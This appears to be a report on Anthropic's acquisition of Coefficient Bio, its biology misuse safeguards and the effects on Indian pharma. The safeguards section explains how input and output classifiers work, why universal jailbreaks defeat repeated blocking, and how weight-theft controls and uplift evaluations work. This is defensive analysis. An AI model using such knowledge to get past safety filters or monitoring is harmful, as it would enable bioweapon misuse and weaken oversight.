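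The draft has seven steps for AI that falls within its scope. Suppose a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants to use a model to decide which trial patients can go home after a dose and which must stay for observation. The company first states the question it needs to answer, then defines the model's exact role in answering it. Next it rates the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a mistake could do. Both are high here. The company then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, reports the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, such as a blood test, or give the model a smaller role.

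This approach fits fairly well with the kind of system Coefficient Bio was building. An agent that suggests a trial design for experts to check carries much less risk than one whose output goes into the application as evidence. Roland still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also lists a January 2026 set of principles for good AI practice, but it would be more useful for a company to know which models the agency has accepted.

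One accepted tool is AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these scores, which can hide a drug's effect, so more consistent scoring could make a trial more reliable. The pathologist remains responsible for the final reading, according to IntuitionLabs.

Regulators are also using AI. The FDA has an AI assistant called Elsa, and the agency's leaders have called AI a top priority. Japan's drug regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work, Roland reports. Even instant reviews would save only about a year, or 7% of a 15-year program.

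## How does Anthropic guard against misuse of its models in biology?

Anthropic screens what people ask its strongest models about biology, hands risky requests to a weaker model, and loosens these limits only for vetted organizations. It believes that its best models, without safeguards, could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It was less sure of the second judgment when it released recent models, and outside reviewers want independent tests of it. There is no public evidence that buying Coefficient Bio changed any of these safeguards.

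### Dual use

Much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both medicine and deliberate harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. The scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

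A filter can't detect a person's intentions, and skilled attackers know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research. A filter strict enough to block all of them would also block some vaccine researchers.

Anthropic makes misuse harder to guard against each time it improves Claude's ability in biology. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases, but in September he listed bioterrorism among its dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and added that commercial incentives can make those dangers more acute. He defends building the models anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the risk depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that well-directed AI will also be one of the best defenses against misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that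 careful developers can make AI turn out well but hardly argues for it.

Amodei's argument is reasonable for models that people can reach only through Anthropic's filters, but weaker for models that anyone can download and run without a filter. If those models become as good at biology as Claude is now, Anthropic's safeguards will prevent much less harm.

### The stricter protections of May 2025

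Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, tied a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities were. Anthropic had to apply a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL) if a model's abilities reached a set threshold, or if the company could not yet show that they were far enough below it. Anthropic released every Claude model before May 2025 under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It began using ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4.

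Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter level. It had ruled out that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed it, but expected later models to come close to needing it. It wanted to develop and test the protections before they became essential.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for Opus 4, describes a trial in which people without special expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could do the laboratory work. But the difference was large enough that Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help novices.

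ASL-3 is meant to stop Claude from guiding someone through the long series of steps needed to make a biological weapon, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic is especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards again and again, and it pays outsiders who report one. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen logins, according to its 2025 account of the safeguards.

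Someone who steals a model can run it without the filters, so Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If a model took up one terabyte, for example, a thief limited to one megabyte per second would need more than 11 days to copy it, which would give security staff time to notice.

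Anthropic designed these controls mainly against skilled criminals and other non-state groups. But in August 2026 it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. A state can put far more people and money into stealing a model, so protection that was adequate for the threat Anthropic described in 2025 may not be adequate against states.

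### How the classifiers work

The most important part of ASL-3 is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude. Anthropic builds and uses them in roughly four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a collection of rules on which content is allowed and which is not.
2. They produce many artificial examples of harmless and harmful requests and answers, and train the classifier to tell them apart.
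3. The finished classifier checks real requests and answers as people use Claude. Checking the answers matters because a user can disguise a question, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information.
4. If the classifier detects a problem, the system steps in. With Claude Fable 5, it sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Even an accurate classifier mostly stops innocent people, because very few users want to build a weapon. Suppose Claude receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would block nine of the harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 1,500.

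Blocking 90% of requests, as in this example, can still give strong protection because an attacker needs many answers. If making a weapon required five answers, and each request had a 10% chance of slipping through, the chance of getting all five at the first attempt would be one in 100,000. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a trick that works on the first request will probably work on the other four. An attacker can also keep trying, so Anthropic has to look for suspicious patterns across conversations as well as check each message.

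### From Fable 5 to the November pause

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. News coverage soon focused on the filter's side effects, as in The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Anthropic had expected users to be frustrated, but it chose a very broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

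On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

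Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Four months after buying Coefficient Bio, Anthropic said this made Fable 5, its best public model, unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos.

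Three weeks later, in his second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 remains available, but the pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't trust its current filters to prevent misuse of a stronger model.

The pause also partly revives an idea that Anthropic had given up. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on one of Anthropic's system cards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Anthropic no longer promised to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world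 could become less safe. It still chose to pause releases in November, though it can reverse that decision.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) focused on another of Amodei's measures, a delay in training the next model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The group wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. For biological misuse, the release pause probably matters more than the training delay, because most attackers can't use a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

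### How much the models help novices and experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

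Anthropic treats several Claude models as having reached CB-1, so it relies on the safeguards to stop them from helping novices and no longer debates whether they could. Most of the recent debate is about CB-2.

Anthropic tests its models in several ways. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, a trial of virology protocols, another built around a catastrophic scenario, and automated tests. Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2 partly because it was bad at judging how complex an experiment should be (*CB Threat Models*, from the same online notes).

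In June, Anthropic called the decision for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgement than for previous models", according to a personal wiki's summary of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one planning exercise, teams of general biologists using the model did better than teams of specialists and completed about 72 working days of work in 16 hours.

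*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card's description of another such exercise. Participants had 16 hours for a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths (a group of metals), which seem to be harmless substitutes for weapons work. Graders then estimated how long the work would have taken without the model. The last column of the table compares their estimates with the 16 hours, counted as two eight-hour days.

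| Model used | Estimated time without the model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 72 working days | 36 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days | 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 working days | 7.5 times |

The tasks or the graders must have differed between the June model and its November successor, because the table shows the June model as almost five times as helpful, which is very unlikely. The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is probably fairer because Anthropic makes it itself, and it suggests a clear improvement.

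Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in time without Claude. But people are poor judges of what they would have managed without help from a model, and the graders' figures are also estimates. A direct comparison with similar teams without Claude would be stronger evidence.

The work's quality was much less alarming than its speed. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts, so expertise still mattered. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, such as citing only loosely relevant papers and mistaking small variations for new ideas. It concluded that the model was very good at searching the literature and analyzing data, but bad at recognizing which details were new or important.

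Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its mind. He expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and isn't convinced that these exercises would reveal the danger in advance.

His objection is a good one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In the spring, according to *CB Threat Models*, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" capable attackers. The September card describes functionally replacing rare experts, which sounds harder to reach. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, but Anthropic should expect suspicion when it revises a safety limit that its models are approaching.

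*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and have others assess the risk independently. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May, and Anthropic had released at least two stronger models since then.

The results support Anthropic's view that its models can't yet replace the best experts, but they give less reason to think Anthropic would notice in time if a later model could.

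### The cost to legitimate scientists

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many legitimate requests the filter still blocks, but Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives a rough upper limit. It reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together, including those for cybersecurity, were triggered in under 5% of sessions. If the biology filter had caused all of those interruptions, an 85% drop would mean it now interrupts fewer than one session in 130.

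This average includes everyone who uses Claude to write code or emails, but the filter may interfere with most of a virologist's working day. The August update did little for researchers like this, because it mainly unblocked questions from patients, students and doctors.

The filter hinders scientists very little outside the blocked subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

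The same page shows a weakness in relying on fallbacks. In a test of designing new proteins that bind a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Redirecting a protein-design request from a model like Mythos to one like Opus 5.5 would therefore protect the public only if the second model also had good safeguards.

Fallbacks can also make research hard to repeat, because a scientist who runs the same analysis twice may get answers from two different models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and every fallback.

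Anthropic's publicity can make these limits more frustrating. Anthropic published its protein-design tests only 11 days after explaining that Fable 5 would keep handing over requests about molecular design. Later that month, it offered free and discounted subscriptions in *Expanding support for scientists*, with a caveat for researchers in biology and chemistry.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

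The Life Sciences Verification Program lets Anthropic judge the customer as well as the request. An unknown user who asks for help with a toxin could be anyone, but an established drug company has a known purpose and much to lose from misuse.

The idea goes back to the 2025 safeguards, under which Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers. Staff vetted them by hand, checking that each user's organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. These are probably still the main criteria, since attackers could gain access through a member with poor security.

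The program was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic opened it more widely later that month and had expanded it again by November. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can now apply through an online form. Vetted members can use Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2's test results suggest that protein design is one likely use.

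Members still face safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "refined", and its usage policy forbids work on biological weapons for everyone. A drug company should therefore expect help with most of its research but some blocks, especially in fields such as virology, where treatments and weapons can involve the same organisms.

Members also have to accept monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos and the model's replies for 30 days to check for misuse. For drug companies, this adds to the risk of exposing confidential research. Under a planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records would stay on the customer's own systems and automated monitoring would check them there. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers with an existing agreement can avoid the 30-day storage. Anthropic doesn't mention the same exception for life scientists.

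The monitoring matters even for vetted organizations, because an employee could misuse the access or an attacker could steal a login. Vetting may also favor large companies. A founder working alone, as Cody Tranbarger did at Mithril, can have a good scientific reason to use the strongest model but would find it harder to prove that the company is legitimate and secure.

### What Coefficient Bio and the laboratory change

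Buying Coefficient Bio may have brought in people who can improve the safeguards. Frey and Stanton know what protein designers ordinarily need to ask, so they could help Anthropic block fewer of those requests. Anthropic consulted its own experts before it changed the filter in August, but it didn't name them in its announcement, and there is no evidence that anyone from Coefficient was involved.

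Their published research is also on antibodies, while the safeguards require people who understand dangerous microbes. Anthropic has looked for such people separately, advertising on the website of the investment firm Index Ventures for a biologist with a doctorate in a field such as virology, or equivalent experience. The job includes stress-testing the safeguards and finding gaps that show up in real use.

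The purchase also gave Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, since it now has more to gain if drug companies can use its best models. Every major change to the biology safeguards since June has allowed more people to do more with the models. Anthropic runs most of the tests, sets the thresholds and sells the models, so its commercial interests could influence its decisions even if everyone involved is honest.

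But Anthropic's behavior so far doesn't suggest that profit simply overrides safety. Two months after the purchase became public, it released Fable 5, its best general model, with almost all biology blocked, which was bad for business with drug companies. The first loosening of these restrictions mainly helped ordinary users. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission, and the Fable 5 launch is a fairly good example. The conflict of interest also existed before the deal, because Anthropic was already selling to large drug companies.

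Anthropic would face a harder decision if a new model reached CB-2. It would then have to restrict a product that drug companies were eager to buy, based on its own evidence. Independent tests would make the right decision more likely, whether or not Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio.

The wet lab raises a different kind of risk because people there handle real organisms. Laboratory biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most dangerous viruses. Anthropic says its lab works only at levels 1 and 2, doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans, and leaves all physical work to human scientists.

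Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) objects that Anthropic's account describes no outside oversight of the lab, though this doesn't prove there is none. In the United States, the main rules on biosafety committees for genetic engineering apply to institutions that receive federal research money, so a private company may have no legal duty to have one. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic's mix of in-house and outside laboratory work was typical of a biotech company. The physical risk seems ordinary if the lab keeps to its limits. But few biotech companies also own an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic has good reason to accept more scrutiny than the law requires.

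The lab could also improve the safety tests. Most of the exercises described here end with a written report, but volunteers working with harmless microbes could show whether Claude also helps people carry out the experiments. It's unclear whether Anthropic plans any such studies, since a spokesperson told Reuters that the lab was not specifically for drug discovery but declined to elaborate. The lab can't be attributed to the deal, because Anthropic's prospectus lists the two as separate investments and no report credits Coefficient Bio's staff with setting up the lab.

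## What does the deal mean for India's pharmaceutical industry?

The Coefficient Bio purchase has had no documented effect on any Indian company. The startup was tiny and had no known business in India, so any effect would have to come from what Anthropic builds with the team. The paperwork that Indian staff do for foreign drug companies is probably the most exposed Indian business, because Claude can already do part of it. Contract laboratories could gain or lose work. Cheaper discovery would help Indian companies invent drugs, but they would still need far more money for human trials.

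### The debate in India

Indian commentary has focused more on AI in general and on Claude Science than on the purchase. Jishnu comes closest to the question in *India has a huge drug dependency problem*, a July 2026 column in the magazine Down To Earth, which asks whether Claude Science could give Indian makers of generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) the breakthrough in finding new drugs that has eluded them. Industry veterans told Jishnu that there are no shortcuts. Scientists need the skill to steer the AI, and companies need "deep pockets" to use it.

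The column also says that newer AI tools can cut drug development from 10–15 years to 2–5 years. That can only be true of the early work, since human trials alone still take a median of ten years.

Jishnu's larger worry, India's dependence on Chinese ingredients, is well founded. *Trade Watch Quarterly* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, reports that five categories make up 84% of India's imports of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make a medicine work. China supplies 66% to 86% of these products. AI might find a cheaper way to make an ingredient, but India would still need factories that could match Chinese prices.

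The government is more optimistic. In December 2025, four months before the purchase, science minister Jitendra Singh said that fears of AI replacing scientists were unfounded, according to The Tribune's *India bets on generative AI to reshape drug discovery* (2025). He said AI was creating value in areas including trial protocols, quality assurance and regulatory submissions. Indian firms sell help with this work to foreign companies, but his reassurance was about scientists, not the people who prepare documents.

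### Generic medicines

India supplies about 20% of the world's generics and ranks third in drug production by volume but only eleventh by value, according to PIB's *India’s Pharmaceuticals in Global Healthcare* (2026), a government background paper. Its drug exports reached $31.12 billion in the year to March 2026, double the figure 11 years earlier (Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Emerges as India's Pharma Export Powerhouse*). Exports in the following six months rose 4.9% to $16.14 billion, according to BioSpectrum India's *India’s pharmaceutical exports grow 4.9% to $16.14 B in H1 FY27*. The United States buys 34% of India's drug exports, Lokmat Times reports.

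NITI Aayog's figures show where India is strong and where it is nearly absent.

| Product | World imports, 2025 | India's exports | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged medicines, including most generics | $571.5 billion | $22.6 billion | 4.0% |
| Blood products, vaccines and immunological products | $390.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Active ingredients | $261.2 billion | $10.0 billion | 3.8% |

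Antibody drugs, Frey and Stanton's specialty, belong in the second row. Better antibody design would therefore help Anthropic's American and European customers long before it helped a typical Indian exporter.

The purchase should have little effect on generics for years. A generics company already knows which molecule to make and which disease it treats, so it has little use for a planner that chooses targets. If AI leads to more new drugs, these companies will have more to copy, but only after the patents expire. Semaglutide, for example, first reached the market in 2017, and its main Indian patent expired in March 2026.

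AI could help sooner with factory quality. In India, the share of FDA inspections that ended in the agency's most serious grade fell from 19% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, compared with a global average of 4%. *Harnessing AI for Drug Discovery*, an opinion article in BioSpectrum India, argues that closing the gap will require AI that catches deviations before they become violations, and predicts that AI will also speed up Indian companies' regulatory submissions. Both uses are plausible, but warnings about deviations only help if managers are willing to stop production.

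### Regulatory writing, drug safety and trial data

Foreign drug companies pay people in India to draft regulatory documents, process reports of side effects, and clean and tabulate trial data. Official trade figures don't show how much this work is worth. NITI Aayog reports that outsourcing and support services made up 63.5% of India's software services exports in 2024–25, but that category includes work for every industry.

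Coefficient Bio's plans overlap most with Indian jobs in regulatory work, because they included regulatory strategy. But much of the outsourced work is preparing documents once the strategy is set, so Claude's ordinary writing and checking skills are a more immediate threat to those jobs than anything the startup was building.

Sending such work to India saves money because employing someone there costs 65% to 70% less than in the US, according to *Built on Scale, Turning to Science* (2026), by BCG and the healthcare investor HealthKois. AI reduces that saving by cutting the hours the work takes. The example below uses the times from Enveda's document review and assumes that an American reviewer costs $100 an hour and an Indian one $33.

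| Method | Cost in the US | Cost in India | Saved by using India |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, 25.9 hours | $2,590 | $855 | $1,735 |
| People with Claude, 2.8 hours | $280 | $92 | $188 |

India is still cheaper, but the saving has fallen by 89%, to $188. A company may decide that this isn't enough to justify sending confidential files to a contractor and managing the work across time zones.

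Indian service firms can respond by using AI themselves. A firm that charges per document would make more profit on each one until competitors cut their prices, and clients might order more documents at the lower prices. Enveda's result comes from one test on manufacturing files, so it may not apply to a full trial report. Drug-safety work will probably change more slowly than drafting, because the drug company remains legally responsible for reporting serious side effects on time and a case that AI misses could harm patients.

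Drug companies may also cut jobs at their own Indian offices. BCG lists Sanofi and Bristol Myers Squibb, both Anthropic customers, among the companies with innovation centers in Hyderabad's Genome Valley. Novo Nordisk, which already uses Claude to write clinical study documents, has a large service center in Bengaluru whose work includes medical writing. If these companies need fewer people, they may start by slowing hiring in India, which is harder to spot than a cancelled contract.

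Anthropic's business in India has so far had little to do with drug research. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans for an office in Bengaluru. The next month Cognizant, an American technology services company with most of its staff in India, said it would make Claude available to up to 350,000 employees. Cognizant handles drug-safety work for pharmaceutical companies, so this agreement may affect document work in India sooner than the Coefficient Bio purchase does. None of the six drug-research partners Anthropic named in October 2026 is Indian.

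### Contract research and manufacturing

Indian contractors also make molecules, test them and manufacture drugs for other companies. ICRA, a credit rating agency, estimates the size of this business at $3.4 billion to $4.0 billion in 2025, while BCG estimates it at about $8 billion in 2024. According to the note on market share in ICRA's *India’s CRDMO industry to expand by 15% per annum* (2026), the agency excludes contract manufacturing of generics, which probably explains much of the gap. By ICRA's definition, India has only 2% to 3% of the world market.

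Forecasts differ too. ICRA expects growth of 15% to 16% a year, which is already ambitious and would bring revenue to between $14 billion and $18 billion by 2035. *Unleashing the Tiger*, a report by Agarwalla, Suryaprakash and colleagues for BCG and an industry group, predicts $22 billion to $25 billion, which would need growth of about 22% a year.

Whether AI adds to this growth depends on how many drug programs it creates and how much laboratory work each one needs. Suppose Indian chemists make 1,000 compounds for each of ten programs, or 10,000 in all. If AI doubles the number of programs but cuts the compounds needed for each to 400, the total falls to 8,000 and the laboratories lose a fifth of their work. At 400 compounds each, the laboratories would gain work only if there were more than 25 programs.

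The later stages of drug development look more promising for India. Every drug that goes into human trials needs animal safety studies and batches made to clinical standards, no matter how few compounds chemists had to try first. Twice as many candidates would mean roughly twice as much of this work. Small companies that rely on AI may also outsource more, as Mithril did. But BigHat used its own automated laboratory, so AI companies won't necessarily send their experiments to contractors.

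Indian contractors are preparing for more complex drugs anyway. Executives expect future growth to come from biologics (drugs made from living sources, such as antibodies), peptides, and products that combine a drug with a device, according to Business Standard's *CDMO players bet on complex products such as biologics, peptides for growth* (2026). *Looking beyond short-term turmoil, Syngene is investing for the future* (Tyer, 2026) reports that Syngene, one of the best-known contractors, has changed its leadership and is adding capacity. These investments would make India better able to manufacture the proteins that AI is good at designing.

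### From copying drugs to inventing them

India spends $2 billion to $3 billion a year on drug research, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion in China and $70 billion to $75 billion in the US, according to BCG. Indian drug companies spend about 7% of their sales on research, while the global norm is 15% to 20% (NITI Aayog). Anything that makes discovery cheaper should help India more than richer countries. CNA's *‘AI lowers the capital needed’* (2026) reports that Indian companies are already using AI to find drug candidates faster and at lower cost, but experts told the broadcaster that AI addresses only part of a long and risky process.

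In 2025 the Bengaluru startup Peptris licensed PEPR124, a drug candidate for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to Revio Therapeutics. BCG calls PEPR124 the first AI-discovered candidate from India that another company has licensed. The license shows that Revio thought the molecule was worth developing, but not yet that it works in patients.

Another startup, Centella, is at an earlier stage. Microsoft says in a customer story that Centella's AI-guided molecules for autoimmune disorders reached "submicromolar potency", meaning they act at concentrations below one millionth of a mole per liter. That is a reasonable starting point for chemists, but many finished drugs are far more potent.

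As far as BCG's account shows, India's biggest success did not depend on AI. Glenmark licensed a cancer antibody, ISB 2001, to AbbVie for $700 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in later payments. Glenmark's research arm, Ichnos, had been spending about $70 million a year, so the upfront payment would cover ten years at that rate. However, Ichnos has its head office in New York, so the deal is better evidence of what an Indian owner can finance than of research done in India.

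Trials are a much bigger obstacle than discovery. In the earlier illustration, companies spend $1.12 billion on trials for every drug approved, including trials of drugs that fail. BCG estimates that trials cost 50% to 60% less in India, which would reduce this to between $450 million and $560 million. Private investors put $731 million into Indian pharma in the year to March 2026. All of that money would have paid for the trials needed to get only one or two drugs approved. A drug tested only in India might also need further trials before the FDA would accept it.

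Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, the founder of the biotechnology company Biocon, says in Business Today's *India is funding biotech startups, but investors aren't coming back* (2026) that access to early-stage money has improved but startups struggle to raise the next round. AI could make this worse for a while, because more startups would reach the expensive stage at the same time.

The government is trying to fill part of the gap. Its Biopharma SHAKTI program, proposed in the 2026–27 budget, would spend 100 billion rupees (about $1 billion) over five years on making biologics in India. It includes a network of more than 1,000 accredited trial sites, according to PIB. Prokerala's *India ready to lead next wave of biopharma innovation* (2026) reports a target of at least 100 biologics by 2047. The trial sites may help inventors more than another AI tool would, since India has about 15% of the world's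 disease burden but runs only about 4% of the world's trials. A separate research scheme, PRIP, had approved 111 projects at its centers of excellence by November 2025, but those centers had filed only six patents.

The price of Coefficient Bio could also make it harder for India to keep its scientists. Anthropic paid more than half as much for one small team as private investors put into all of Indian pharma in a year. Indian companies can't match such offers, and a researcher who understands both AI and drug development now has a stronger reason to move to the US or start a company there. No reports show scientists leaving because of the deal, but losing them is the most direct way the purchase itself, rather than Claude, could affect India.

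### Which effects would come first?

| Possible effect | When it could appear | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Less outsourced document work | Now to 2027 | Service firms hire fewer people or charge less per document while clients file as many applications as before |
| More or less laboratory work | One to three years | Contractors report more programs from AI companies, or fewer compounds per program |
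| More manufacturing for trials | Two to five years | AI-designed drugs make up a growing share of new manufacturing contracts |
| More drugs invented in India | Ten years or more | Indian candidates succeed in Phase II and Phase III |

The dates are rough guesses. *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map*, by Ilancheran, finds that drug discovery still dominates the AI deals that pharmaceutical companies sign, followed by clinical development. This is weak evidence that laboratories will be affected before document firms, because a count of deals misses much of the change in document work. A company needs only a subscription to have Claude draft a document.

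Revenue alone will be a poor guide to AI's effect on Indian contractors. Drug companies are moving work from China to India to make their supply chains safer, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *India’s CDMOs, CRDMOs to benefit from global biopharma’s increased outsourcing*, so contractors could grow quickly even if AI reduced the work in each program. For document firms, the number of employees per filing would be more informative than total sales, but they rarely publish it.
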